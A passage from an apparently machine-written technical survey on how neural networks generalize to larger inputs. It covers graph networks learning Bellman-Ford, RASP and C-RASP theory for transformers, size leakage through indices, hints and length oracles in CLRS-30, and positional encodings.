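| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 100 |
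| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

In step 2, the distance of a drops from 4 to 3 because the route through b has length 1 + 2. Node c gets a distance of 5 in the same step, based on the old distance of a, and drops to 4 one step later. Further steps change nothing. In general, K steps find the shortest routes that use at most K edges.

A graph neural network that takes the smallest of its incoming messages already has most of this algorithm built in. It only has to learn to add a neighbour's distance to an edge weight. Choosing an architecture whose computation resembles a known algorithm is called algorithmic alignment. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) write that alignment reduces the number of training examples a network needs, citing *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* by Xu, Li and colleagues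 (2020). Researchers had also suggested that alignment helps with larger instances, and Nerem and colleagues set out to prove it.

Their theorem covers a network with L rounds of message passing and minimum pooling, in which feed-forward networks of m layers compute the messages and updates. The network learns K steps of Bellman-Ford, where K is at most L. Most of the training graphs are paths with K + 1 edges, of which at most two have a weight other than zero, and three other small graphs complete the set. The loss is

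mean absolute error + η × (number of non-zero parameters)

Suppose a trained network's loss is within ε of the lowest possible value, and let M be the number of nodes in the training set that the source can reach. Then each output lies between (1 − Mε) and (1 + Mε) times the true K-step distance on any graph with non-negative weights, whatever its size or shape. The theorem requires ε < η < 1/(2M(mL + mK + K)).

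The proof depends on counting parameters. A network needs mL + mK + K non-zero parameters to implement Bellman-Ford, and no network with fewer can fit the training graphs. Since each extra parameter adds η to the loss and ε is smaller than η, a network that meets the condition has exactly this minimum number. With so few parameters, it can do little except rescale distances and weights before adding them, and it can fit the training graphs only if the scaling factors are close to their correct values. With K = L = m = 2, the minimum is 10 parameters. If the training set has 100 reachable nodes, η must be below 0.0005, and a loss within 0.0001 of the lowest value guarantees an error of at most 1%.

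If every training edge had a weight of 0 or 1, a network that treated all larger weights as 1 would make no training errors. Including an edge of weight 5 in the training set would reveal the error. The penalty also helps rule out this procedure, because capping the weights takes at least one parameter that plain addition does not need.

Ordinary training does not minimize this loss. The number of non-zero parameters changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. Instead, Nerem and colleagues penalized the sum of the parameters' absolute values. They trained a two-round network on two steps of Bellman-Ford and tested it on 200 graphs, including complete graphs with up to 200 nodes. The average relative error was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it.

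On sparse random graphs with 1,000 nodes, the unpenalized network had an error of 0.018, compared with 0.0035 for the penalized one. When the researchers ran each network three times in a row to cover six steps, the unpenalized network's error rose to 0.095, while the penalized network's stayed at 0.004. Testing only a single pass on large graphs would not have shown most of this difference.

The theorem's condition is about the loss that training reaches, so an experimenter can check it after training. The check is possible here because the training set is explicit and the lowest possible loss is known, neither of which is true for most tasks.

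### Which other graph algorithms a finite training set can determine

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, extend the guarantee to other algorithms by a different argument. It needs a measure of distance between inputs under which a finite number of training instances comes close to every possible input, including graphs of any size. It also needs the outputs of both the network and the target algorithm to change only gradually as the input changes. Let f be the network, f* the target, x any input and x′ the nearest training instance. Then

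|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − f*(x′)| + |f*(x′) − f*(x)|

A penalty on how fast the network's output can change keeps the first term small, and a low training error keeps the second small. The third is small because the target changes gradually. The argument covers a fixed number of steps of Bellman-Ford and of PageRank (which scores web pages by the links they receive). It also covers the knapsack problem (picking the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit) when the number of items is bounded.

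The general theorem guarantees that a suitable training set exists but doesn't show how to find it. For K steps of Bellman-Ford, Wittig and colleagues construct one with only K + 1 path graphs. They also replace the count of non-zero parameters with a weighted sum of absolute values, which gradient descent can reduce. Their result requires the network to have exactly K rounds and to pass a single number in each pooled message. Both the penalty and the edge weights in the training set grow exponentially with K, so the result suits small numbers of steps best.

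The experiments used two- and three-round networks and tested them on graphs of up to 1,024 nodes. Test error did not increase between 64 and 1,024 nodes on any of three families of graphs. In a separate comparison at 64 nodes, a network that could mark a particular node had errors of about 0.003, while a standard network that could not had errors of 0.84 to 0.97. Distances from a source depend on which node is the source, so the standard network cannot represent the task, and better training instances would not have helped it.

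Some tasks, such as counting a node's neighbours, fall between these cases. A network that adds up its messages can easily compute the count. But the number of neighbours has no upper limit, and graphs with 10, 11, 12 and more neighbours per node all stay at least a fixed distance apart, so no finite training set comes close to them all. The guarantee therefore does not apply, although this does not prove that the network would fail to learn the count.

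Path graphs are trees, and breadth-first and depth-first search give the same distances on trees. The K + 1 training graphs are therefore also consistent with a procedure that returns the length of whichever route depth-first search finds. The theorem can still guarantee Bellman-Ford because the architecture and the penalty exclude that procedure. A graph network with another kind of pooling and no penalty, trained on the same paths, would not have this guarantee. Wittig and colleagues also do not prove that gradient descent will reach a low enough loss, even with the right architecture.

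### Short programs for transformers

No comparable training set is known for transformers in general, and the theory concentrates on which tasks they can learn from short sequences at all. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) starts from RASP, a programming language for describing what a transformer can compute. RASP programs have no loops, and their operations either transform every position of a sequence in parallel or move information between positions as attention does. RASP-L is a more restricted version in which each line of code takes at most one transformer layer.

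Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer sequences if a single transformer can solve the task at every length, a RASP-L program exists for the task, and the training data are diverse enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails on other inputs. They reason that transformers tend to learn the shortest program that fits the training data.

Zhou and colleagues' first example is counting from one number to another. At each step, a correct program finds the two endpoints and the last number written, then stops if that number is the second endpoint and otherwise adds one. A transformer trained on counts of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on counts of 100. If every training count had contained exactly ten numbers, a rule that stops after ten would have fitted the training data equally well. Varying the length of the training sequences excludes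 this rule, and Zhou and colleagues use the range of training lengths as a simple stand-in for diversity.

According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), the tasks that fit the conjecture include counting, sorting, finding the most frequent element and copying a sequence without repeated tokens. Addition, parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even) and copying with repeats have no known RASP-L program, and transformers trained on them fail at greater lengths. Repeats matter because a simple way to copy is to take the token just written, find it in the original sequence and output the one after it. If that token occurs twice in the original, the rule doesn't determine which occurrence to use.

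The conjecture has weak points. Failing to find a program does not prove that none exists, and RASP-L lacks the full formal definition that such a proof would need. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also doubts that a short program implies easy learning, on the grounds that a large transformer with random initial weights mixes many computations together. The sorting experiments of Gatmiry and colleagues also raise a problem for it. Sorting has a RASP-L program, yet only some of their networks trained on the same data learned a method that works on longer lists. Perhaps the random lists were too uniform to meet the diversity condition, since the faulty one-layer method was almost always right on them. That would be consistent with the conjecture, but an experimenter would have had trouble noticing the uniformity in advance.

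### C-RASP and the idealized learner

C-RASP is a fully defined relative of RASP-L, so researchers can prove that a task has no program in it. Its programs handle true-or-false values and counts, and they can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far have some property. Checking whether brackets balance takes three counts: the opening brackets so far, the closing brackets so far, and the positions at which the closing brackets outnumbered the opening ones. The brackets balance if the first two counts are equal at the end and the third is zero. The same program works at any length. Parity has no C-RASP program, because the language cannot test whether a count is odd.

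Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove a guarantee for tasks with C-RASP programs. They imagine a learner that receives the correct output for every input of up to n/2 tokens. Among the transformers that can handle n tokens and reproduce these outputs exactly, it picks one with nearly the lowest complexity. Complexity includes the number of layers and attention heads, the size of the weights, the numerical precision, and the strength of attention between distant positions. For every large enough n, the transformer it picks is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens.

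The proof works because a limit on complexity leaves only a finite number of underlying algorithms. Each wrong one differs from the target at some length, so training inputs that are long enough rule them all out. Positional information must also either repeat at regular intervals or relate only nearby positions.

Several of these assumptions fail in practice. There are more than two million binary strings of up to 20 bits and about 2 × 10^15 of up to 50, so no training set can include every input of even moderate length. Gradient descent does not search for the least complex network that fits, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialization tends to keep attention between distant positions weak. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that C-RASP guarantees rest on this idealized model of learning. The theorem also does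 not specify how large n has to be, which is what someone designing a training set most needs to know.

### How long the training sequences must be

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* proves that there is no computable bound on the required training length for C-RASP as a whole, even for programs with only two layers. For a restricted part of C-RASP, equivalent to transformers with fixed numerical precision, the paper gives an exponential bound and proves that it cannot be improved in general.

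*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) obtains a polynomial bound by measuring strings in compressed form, with repeated parts written as powers, so a thousand copies of "ab" count as a short string. If this carries over to practice, training on long, repetitive sequences might provide much of the benefit of training on long sequences in general, but the network would still have to process long strings.

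In October 2026, Henry and colleagues showed that for fixed-precision transformers of given sizes, there is a length C such that if two of them agree on all strings of up to C symbols, they agree on all strings. As such a transformer reads a string, the set of features it can detect never shrinks, so comparing two of them involves a limited number of stages. Strings of C symbols are long enough to reach every stage.

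One of their tasks is to detect whether a string of a's and b's contains at least a certain number of blocks, where a block is an unbroken run of one letter. Suppose the right threshold is six and a rival rule uses seven. The two rules disagree only once a sixth block has begun, so strings with fewer than six letters cannot distinguish them, and longer strings may not do so often. In the experiments, each letter had a 5% chance of starting a new block. At that rate, about one in 500 strings of 20 letters reaches a sixth block, compared with about 56% of strings of 100 letters. For the same total number of letters, the longer strings thus provide about 55 times as many examples on which the rules disagree.

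The general result has the same form. If the training set has N random strings of K symbols from an alphabet of s symbols, the error on longer strings is, with high probability, at most

constant / (N × a(K))

where a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/s. With s = 2 and C = 10, a(K) is 1/1024 for strings of 10 symbols and about 0.59 for strings of 20. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600. Beyond this range, a(K) is close to 1 and more length brings little. Below C it is zero, and the theorem promises nothing however many strings the training set contains.

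These guarantees assume that the transformer has no positional encodings (apart from an extension that allows attention to nearby positions) and that it fits the training data perfectly. They do not account for how gradient descent would find the network that the learner picks. The constants depend on how many different numbers the network can represent, and at normal precision they are so large that Henry and colleagues do not offer realistic values for actual models. An experimenter therefore cannot use the theory to establish that, for example, 40 symbols are enough.

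Their experiments with ordinary gradient descent agree with the general pattern. They kept only the runs with perfect training accuracy and tested on strings five times as long as those in training. More complex target functions needed more and longer training strings, while the size of the trained network made surprisingly little difference.

### How well the theories predict experiments

According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), Huang and colleagues found that the C-RASP framework separated successes from failures across a range of tasks. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) have since compared it with six other theories in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*. They trained small transformers on instances of size 8 to 32 and tested them on instances up to size 256. For each task, they used 27 configurations (three model sizes and nine positional encodings)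 with five random seeds each. They counted a task as solved if at least one trained network reached 90% accuracy at every size, with accuracy corrected for guessing on most tasks.

C-RASP predicted 13 of the 16 outcomes correctly, more than any other theory. That is only three more than predicting failure every time would have got right, because transformers failed on ten of the tasks. C-RASP was right about eight of the nine tasks it classified as hard and five of the seven it classified as easy.

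Its one wrong prediction of failure was for a task that requires finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and reporting what came after it. C-RASP cannot express this lookup, but real attention can, and networks with five of the 27 configurations generalized to the longest inputs. The two wrong predictions of success were for bracket tasks with limited nesting depth. Even when a prediction of success is correct, success may be rare. For brackets without a depth limit, only one seed in one configuration succeeded at every size.

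The parity results show that some failures do not come from the choice of training instances. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so a training set of 65,536 examples presumably contained nearly all of them many times. No rival procedure could have fitted these data and been wrong at that length. The networks still got only 50% to 59% of their training examples right. C-RASP correctly predicts failure on parity, but as Altabaa and colleagues note, the networks here seem to fail because training does not find a solution. Training accuracy should therefore be the first thing to check after a failure, since better instances cannot help a network that has not fitted its current ones.

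### Checking a training set against rival procedures

None of these theorems guarantees that the training set of a typical maze network or transformer determines the procedure, but an experimenter can use the same reasoning. They can write the intended procedure and each plausible rival as ordinary programs, run them all on every training instance, and count how often their outputs differ. This takes little computation and can be done before training any network.

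| Task and training set | Rival procedure | Disagreements in training | Instances that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search on trees | Depth-first search | None | Any graph with a triangle |
| Shortest path in perfect mazes | Dead-end filling | None | Mazes with loops |
| Shortest path on 5×5 grids of cells | Connecting cells up to 25 steps apart | None | Longer paths, which need larger grids |
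| At least six blocks, 20-letter strings | At least seven blocks | About 1 string in 500 | Longer strings, or more frequent changes of letter |

Where the count is zero, the next step is to find the smallest instances on which the programs differ. The rule with a 25-step limit first fails on a 6×6 grid of cells, which can contain a path of 35 steps. Bansal and colleagues draw this grid as an 11×11 maze, only slightly larger than the 9×9 mazes in training. Adding some 11×11 mazes with paths longer than 25 steps would penalize this rule during training and still leave 59×59 mazes far outside the training range.

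Having only a few training instances that separate two procedures can be almost as bad as having none. If the procedures disagree on 0.2% of instances, a training set of 1,000 contains about two such cases, and a network that learns the unintended procedure still has a training accuracy of about 99.8%. The experimenter can deliberately generate more of these cases rather than rely on random generation. However, keeping some kinds of separating instances out of training is worthwhile, so that the test still contains arrangements that were not in the training set.

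The list of rival rules will never be complete, because networks can learn rules that nobody thought of. One way to find more is to train several networks on the same data and look for new instances on which their answers differ. Each such instance shows that the training set allows more than one rule, and studying the instance may reveal the rule that one of the networks follows.

An experimenter who cannot add separating instances, for example because a benchmark fixes the training set, should report which rival procedures the training set does not exclude. If a network trained only on trees behaves like depth-first search on other graphs, it has learned a procedure that fits its data, even though that procedure does not match breadth-first search. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect generalization in such a case.

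## Keeping instance size out of the inputs and the test setup

Size leakage occurs when information about the size of an instance reaches the network through its inputs or the test setup. If an input feature shifts with size, a sound procedure can fail on large instances because the feature takes values the network did not see in training. The test software can also let an incomplete procedure pass by doing part of the task, such as supplying the correct length of the answer.

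### The node index in CLRS-30

Each node in a CLRS-30 graph has an index, (i − 1)/n for node i of n, that gives its place in the node order. In some tasks, such as finding bridges, the index only serves to tell nodes apart, but other tasks depend on the order. The benchmark's depth-first search, for example, starts at the node with the lowest index and always moves to the unvisited neighbour with the lowest index, so the network has to compare indices.

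The indices run from 0 to just below 1 for any graph size, so they get closer together as the graph grows. Consecutive indices differ by 1/16 (0.0625) in a 16-node graph and by 1/64 (about 0.0156) in a 64-node graph. A network trained only on 16-node graphs may rely on the wider spacing, or it may fail to identify the larger of two numbers 0.0156 apart.

Mahdavi and colleagues separated this problem from the difficulty of larger graphs. They took a network that was perfect at depth-first search on 16-node graphs and tested it on the 16 lowest-indexed nodes of a 64-node graph, with the edges among them. Such a subgraph has the same size and density as the training graphs. Only the indices differ, running from 0 to 0.23 instead of 0 to 0.94. The network failed, although a program that compares indices would work equally well on both. An ordinary test on 64-node graphs could not have distinguished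 this fault from a weakness in the search itself.

The researchers tried two repairs. The simpler one draws n random numbers between 0 and 1 for each training graph, sorts them and assigns them in order as indices. The order survives, but the spacing no longer means anything. This slowed training, so they used random indices for only about half of the training graphs. The test graphs kept their evenly spaced indices. Random indices should help because the network often has to compare numbers as close together as those in the test graphs. With 16 random indices, the chance that two consecutive ones lie less than 1/64 apart is 1 − (1 − 1/64)^16, or about 22%.

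The other repair removes the index and gives the network one bit for each ordered pair of nodes. The bit is 1 if the first node comes before the second. These bits look the same at every size, but the network has to exchange messages between all pairs of nodes and work out the overall order from the pairwise comparisons. The table gives percentage scores on the larger test instances for a network of this kind.

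| Task | Evenly spaced index | Random ordered index | Pairwise order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 15.1 | 25.3 | 28.2 |
| Stretch of a list with the largest sum | 23.8 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
| Cheapest order for multiplying matrices | 65.2 | 91.5 | 80.9 |
| Topological sort | 68.8 | 70.1 | 67.3 |
| String matching | 11.5 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| Average of seven tasks | 54.9 | 63.2 | 61.2 |

The two tasks missing from the table, breadth-first search and shortest paths in graphs without cycles, scored above 99% with all three. In a second network, which passes messages only along the edges of the graph, random indices raised the average over all 24 distinct tasks from 69.2% to 71.1%. Enlarging the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 graphs had brought a much larger gain of 8.3 points. The index was therefore a fault, and a large one on a few tasks, but it explains only part of the failure on depth-first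 search, where both networks still scored below a third.

Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, introduced random ordered indices at about the same time. They were particularly concerned about string matching, where the original training set always used a four-character pattern in a string of fixed length, so a network could learn where the pattern begins from the index alone. They also varied the pattern length from one to eight characters and trained on graphs of 4 to 16 nodes. With these and other changes, the score on the simplest string-matching algorithm rose from about 4% to 79%. Random indices alone did not improve string matching in Mahdavi and colleagues' experiments, so most of this gain probably came from the other changes or their combination.

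Sometimes the best fix is to omit the position index. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, point out that sorting needs positions only to break ties, and that the benchmark's generator produces no ties. They dropped the index wherever the output does not depend on it, and kept it for depth-first search, topological sort and strongly connected components.

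### The number of processing steps

A recurrent network also needs a rule for when to stop. CLRS-30 supplies hints, which record the intermediate states of the true algorithm, and software often uses the length of this record to run the network for exactly as many steps as the algorithm took on that instance.

This number can contain information about the solution. If the task were to find the distance from the start to the farthest node, the step count of a breadth-first search would almost be the answer. Even when the number doesn't help in this way, supplying it means the network doesn't have to determine when to stop. A network that reaches the right answer and then changes it to a wrong one, as HRM did on easy Sudokus, could score perfectly if the software always read its output at the right moment.

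Mahdavi and colleagues ran their networks for 32 steps on every instance, so the number of steps did not reveal the instance's size. However, 32 steps may be too few. Depth-first search visits one node at a time, so a network that imitates it step by step cannot finish a 64-node graph in 32 steps.

In other designs, the network's own state determines when to stop. *ReasoNet* (2016) describes a network that computes a probability of stopping at each step. When deciding whether one node of a graph can be reached from another, it took more steps on instances that needed a deeper breadth-first search. The researchers still had to set a maximum of 15 steps for small graphs and 25 for large ones.

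Georgiev, Buffelli and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoning*, use the fact that a finished algorithm usually has nothing left to change. Their network looks for a state H that satisfies

H = P(H)

where P is one round of message passing on the given graph. It starts with all states at zero and returns the first state that differs from the next by less than a set threshold. It needs no true step count in training or in testing. Simply repeating P took more rounds than the original algorithm, so they used a solver that combines earlier states to get to the solution faster.

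A rule that stops the network once its state stops changing can stop it too early. Bubble sort, for example, may compare two numbers that are already in order and leave the list unchanged long before the whole list is sorted, so the state has to include the algorithm's place in the list as well. Averaging the change over all nodes can also stop the network too early, because a few nodes that are still changing barely affect the average in a large graph. Adding up the changes makes the same threshold stricter as the graph grows. Using the largest change at any single node avoids both problems.

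### Intermediate hints

Hints can also reveal the solution itself. For bubble sort, each hint contains the current order of the elements and the two to compare next. If a network received the correct hints during a test, the last one would contain an almost or completely sorted list. The earlier ones would correct every mistake before the next step, so the test would measure accuracy on single steps and miss how errors accumulate over a long run. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues, 2023) states that CLRS-30 allows hints in training but withholds them at evaluation, so the network has to rely on its own predictions.

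In the benchmark's original training setup, the network received the correct hints about half the time. Ibarz and colleagues stopped this because a network that often receives correct hints may learn to rely on them. Feeding in the correct hints made results considerably worse on sorting and Kruskal's algorithm for minimum spanning trees, although it helped with one string-matching algorithm. They also found that eleven of the algorithms had a hint that never changed and only listed the nodes in a fixed order. Since a network could overfit to the order at the training size, they turned this hint into an input.

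Networks can do without hints. When Mahdavi and colleagues trained one of the benchmark's standard networks with and without them, its average score on larger instances was 51% with hints and 60% without. It did better without hints on 22 of the 30 algorithms. A possible reason, suggested by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, is that hints force a network to follow a sequential algorithm. Their network without hints instead settled almost all of its output for insertion sort in the first few steps.

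Bevilacqua and colleagues instead used hints to teach a network to ignore size. Bubble sort first compares 2 with 1 and swaps them on both [2, 1, 3] and [2, 1, 5, 3]. They enlarged training instances in ways that leave the algorithm's next step unchanged, and trained the network to represent the relevant part of both versions similarly. They report up to threefold improvements on larger test instances. The same pairs could serve as a test, since a network that has learned bubble sort should make the same first comparison on both lists.

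### Where the output ends

In most CLRS-30 tasks, the network gives one answer per node or edge, so the input determines the size of the output. A network that writes its answer token by token must also predict where the answer ends, usually by producing an end-of-sequence token. Networks trained on short sequences tend to produce this token too early on longer ones. Researchers can avoid this problem with a length oracle, which lets the network write past the end and then cuts the output at the correct length.

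Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, asked whether learning to predict the end of a sequence also damages the rest of the output. They trained pairs of LSTMs (recurrent networks that read a sequence one token at a time) on nested brackets of two types, with and without an end-of-sequence token. They then tested whether the networks strongly preferred the right type of closing bracket, which does not require predicting the end. All the networks were perfect at the training length. On sequences about ten times as long, with nesting up to six levels deep, those trained with the token scored 68% and those trained without it scored 98%. The internal states of the networks trained with the token drifted steadily with position in the sequence, and on long sequences they moved beyond the range seen in training.

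The researchers also used SCAN, a set of artificial commands that the network translates into lists of actions. For example, "walk left twice" becomes "turn left, walk, turn left, walk". The table gives the percentage of long test outputs that were entirely correct. The first column of scores comes from networks that choose where to end their output, and the other two from networks with a length oracle.

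| Network and longest training output | Own ending | Oracle, trained with end token | Oracle, trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 22 actions | 16 | 18 | 61 |
| Transformer, 22 actions | 0 | 53 | 58 |
| LSTM, 26 actions | 61 | 71 | 83 |
| Transformer, 26 actions | 0 | 76 | 82 |

Despite its score of zero, the transformer had learned something that applies to longer outputs, since it produced the right actions more than half the time once the oracle decided when to end the output. The LSTM trained on up to 22 actions hardly benefited from the oracle unless it had trained without the end token. In German-to-English translation, leaving out the token did not consistently improve results, perhaps because ordinary sentences contain other clues to their length.

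The oracle can also make a network look better than it is. The networks trained without the end token sometimes completed a command containing "thrice" by repeating the last few actions. A network that repeats "turn left, walk" indefinitely will be scored as correct if the oracle cuts the output after the third round, even though the oracle supplied the count. A score with a length oracle therefore shows only whether the content is right up to the cut, not whether the network can carry out the whole task. A network trained without an end token also cannot be used on its own. For the brackets, a separate classifier trained on the network's internal states detected where a sequence may end with at least 92% accuracy on the long sequences, so a network can sometimes get a stopping rule that does not depend on the position in the sequence.

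### Image borders, averages and normalization

Convolutional networks have no index, but they can pick up information about size at the edges of the picture. When a layer processes a pixel at the edge, some of the pixel's immediate neighbours lie outside the picture, and most networks set these missing values to zero. After the first layer, even solid wall usually has non-zero features, so the network can tell the padding from the maze.

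Each further layer carries this signal one pixel inwards. With one pixel per square, it reaches the centre of a 9×9 maze after 5 layers and the centre of a 59×59 maze after 30. So in training, every square soon receives information about its distance from the edges, which a network could use as rough coordinates. In a large maze, this information arrives much later and indicates distances that never occurred in training. Bansal and colleagues' network solved 201×201 mazes, so it cannot depend much on such coordinates, but when a network fails, it is worth checking whether it relies on them.

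Averages over all nodes change with size as well. If one node in a graph is marked with a 1 and all others with a 0, the average is 1/16 in a 16-node graph and 1/64 in a 64-node graph. A network that detects the mark by comparing the average with a fixed threshold between these values will miss it in the larger graph. Normalizing a feature by its mean and spread over all nodes causes a similar problem, because each node's value then depends on the number and values of the other nodes.

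Attention has the same weakness because its weights always add up to 1. Suppose the relevant node's attention score is 4 higher than the scores of all the other nodes, which are equal. With n nodes, its weight is e^4/(e^4 + n − 1), which is 78% for 16 nodes and 46% for 64. At 64 nodes, the relevant node still has the largest weight, but more than half of the result comes from irrelevant nodes.

Ibarz and colleagues' network takes the largest incoming message instead of the average and normalizes each node's features separately, so extra nodes with small values make no difference. The maximum still tends to grow with the number of nodes, but the growth can be small. For random numbers between 0 and 1, the expected maximum is about 0.94 with 16 numbers and 0.98 with 64.

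### Outside help in the Continuous Thought Machine

The Continuous Thought Machine is a recurrent network that Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025) tested on mazes and other tasks. It receives a picture of a maze, runs for 75 internal steps, and then outputs a list of 100 moves (left, right, up, down or wait). The researchers trained it on 39×39 mazes. If the route was longer than 100 moves, the network had to give only the first 100.

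To solve longer routes, the researchers ran the network repeatedly, moving the start marker in the picture after each run to the last valid position the network's moves had reached. Run this way, it was nearly perfect on routes of any length in 39×39 mazes. Its accuracy declined on 99×99 mazes, which the researchers attribute to the greater distance between start and goal.

The program around the network stores the current position, discards moves after an invalid one, and determines when to start again. On 39×39 mazes, it splits a long route into a series of problems like those in training, each with a picture of the same size and at most 100 moves to find. A network that solves each problem reliably can complete the route without any ability to extrapolate.

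Still, the network has to do more than follow corridors, because the correct turn at a junction may depend on a part of the maze more than 100 moves away, and the surrounding program has no access to the solution. The result therefore shows that the network can choose good moves towards a distant goal from many starting points, but not that the network alone can plan or output a route longer than 100 moves.

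The 99×99 mazes are a stronger test of extrapolation because each application involves a larger picture than any in training, and the results on them were weaker. Darlow and colleagues gave the network no positional encoding so that it could run on pictures of any size. But if its convolutional layers pad with zeros, the borders could still supply information about position, and losing that information might be another reason for the decline.

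The researchers also ran the network for twice as many internal steps as in training, without moving the start marker. In an example with a route much longer than 100 moves, its attention continued along the rest of the path. They take this as a sign that it had learned a general procedure. This is better evidence about the network itself than the results of applying it repeatedly, but the mazes were the same size as in training, and the network traced the rest of the route with its attention, which is not the same as reporting it.

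### A checklist of controls

An experimenter can check for most of these leaks without training another network, although the first control works best if it is already part of training.

1. Use random ordered indices in training if the task depends on order, and leave the index out if it does not. Then test small instances with the indices they would have as part of a large one, as in the first quarter of a 64-node graph. A drop in accuracy points to the index.

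2. Embed a small instance in a large frame. Place a 9×9 maze inside a 59×59 picture and fill the rest with wall, or add 48 unconnected nodes to a 16-node graph. The solution to the original part should stay the same. If the network solves these instances but fails on full-sized ones, the size of the frame is not what defeats it. A failure is harder to interpret, because large areas of solid wall are themselves unfamiliar. It helps to repeat the test with a second, sealed-off maze as filling, and with the small maze in the centre and in a corner.

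3. Let the network or a fixed formula decide when to stop. A formula may use anything that is visible in the input, such as running for twice as many steps as there are nodes, but nothing taken from the solution. It must give the same number for every instance with the same visible properties.

4. Withhold correct hints and output lengths during the test. If a length oracle is useful for finding the cause of a failure, report its score next to the score for outputs that the network ended itself.

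5. Treat any program that restarts the network, checks its moves or edits its input as part of the system under test. Report the score for a single application as well, and run the same program with a simple rule in place of the network, such as always taking the open passage that points most directly at the goal. If the simple rule also does well, the surrounding program deserves much of the credit.

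## Positional encodings in transformers

Attention compares tokens by their content, regardless of their order. If every token can attend to every other token, shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way, so the network could not distinguish 12 from 21. Most transformers therefore use a positional encoding, which indicates where each token is in the sequence.

The positional signal changes when the sequence grows. A network trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens has never processed a token at position 60. If it fails on an input of 60 tokens, it may have learned a faulty procedure, or the position values may be unfamiliar, as with the node index in CLRS-30. Some graph tasks can do without the node index, but order matters in nearly every task written as text.

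In attention, each token has a query vector and a key vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score, and the other token's weight is proportional to the exponential of that score. Positional encodings differ in whether they change the vectors, the scores, or neither.

### Absolute positions

The simplest scheme gives each position its own vector, which the network adds to the embedding of the token at that position. Training adjusts these vectors along with the other weights. GPT-3 used this learned absolute encoding (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023, *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*). If training stops at 40 tokens, the vector for position 60 either does not exist or still holds its random starting values, so we can't tell from a failure at position 60 whether the network learned the right procedure.

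The original transformer computed its position vectors from a formula instead, so that a vector exists for every position:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

PE(pos, 2i + 1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

Here pos is the position, d is the length of the vector and i numbers its pairs of coordinates. Each pair rotates like a clock hand as the position increases. The fastest pair completes a turn in about 6.3 positions, and the slowest takes tens of thousands. For a pair that turns by 0.01 radians per position, the sine rises from 0.01 to 0.39 over the 40 positions used in training. At position 500 it is −0.96, far outside that range. The formula therefore gives a vector for position 500 that the network has not learned to use.

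### Distances between tokens

Other schemes encode how far apart two tokens are. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), now the usual choice in large language models, rotates each pair of query and key coordinates by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair of coordinates has lengths |q| and |k| in the two vectors, it contributes

|q| |k| cos(φ + θ(m − n))

to the score, where m and n are the two positions, θ is the speed of rotation and φ is the angle between the pairs before rotation. Only the distance m − n matters. With φ = 0 and θ = 0.01, the cosine stays between 0.92 and 1 for all distances in a 40-token input, so this pair adds almost the same amount to every score. At a distance of 314 the cosine is −1, and the pair subtracts as much as it used to add.

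ALiBi leaves the vectors alone and subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

score = q · k − s(m − n)

Suppose the slope s is 0.1. A token 10 places back loses 1 point, which multiplies its weight by 0.37. A token 100 places back loses 10 points, which multiplies its weight by about 0.00005. On inputs longer than those in training, the penalties grow larger than any the model was trained with, and distant tokens get almost no weight unless their content matches extremely well. This does little harm when a task needs only nearby tokens, but copying a long sequence requires distant ones.

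T5, the text-to-text transformer from the maze experiments, takes its adjustments from a learned table, which has one entry for all distances above a threshold. If training includes such distances, longer inputs never use an untrained entry. However, the adjustments are the same for all of those distances, so they can't be used to tell one from another.

### No encoding at all

In a decoder-only transformer, the type behind most language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This restriction lets the model work out positions without any positional encoding, an option known as NoPE. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove this with a construction in which the sequence opens with a special start token and one attention head in the first layer gives every token the same score. The token at position t can attend to t tokens, so each gets a weight of 1/t. If the start token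 carries the value 1 and all others carry 0, the head outputs 1/t, from which the network can compute t. A later layer can then obtain the distance between a token at position t and an earlier one at position i, because the query (1, −t) and the key (i, 1) have the dot product i − t.

The 1/t signal also changes with length. It drops by about 0.0024 between positions 20 and 21, but by only 0.000006 between positions 400 and 401. A network trained on 20-token sequences also receives no values below 0.05 during training. NoPE therefore removes the untrained vectors but does not make the positional signal independent of length.

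### The 2023 comparison and the dispute over it

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared sinusoidal encoding, RoPE, ALiBi, T5's table and NoPE. They trained decoder-only transformers with about 107 million weights from scratch on ten tasks, including copying, reversing, addition, sorting, parity and SCAN. Most tasks used training instances of length 1 to 20 and test instances of length up to 40. They ran each combination of task and encoding with three random seeds.

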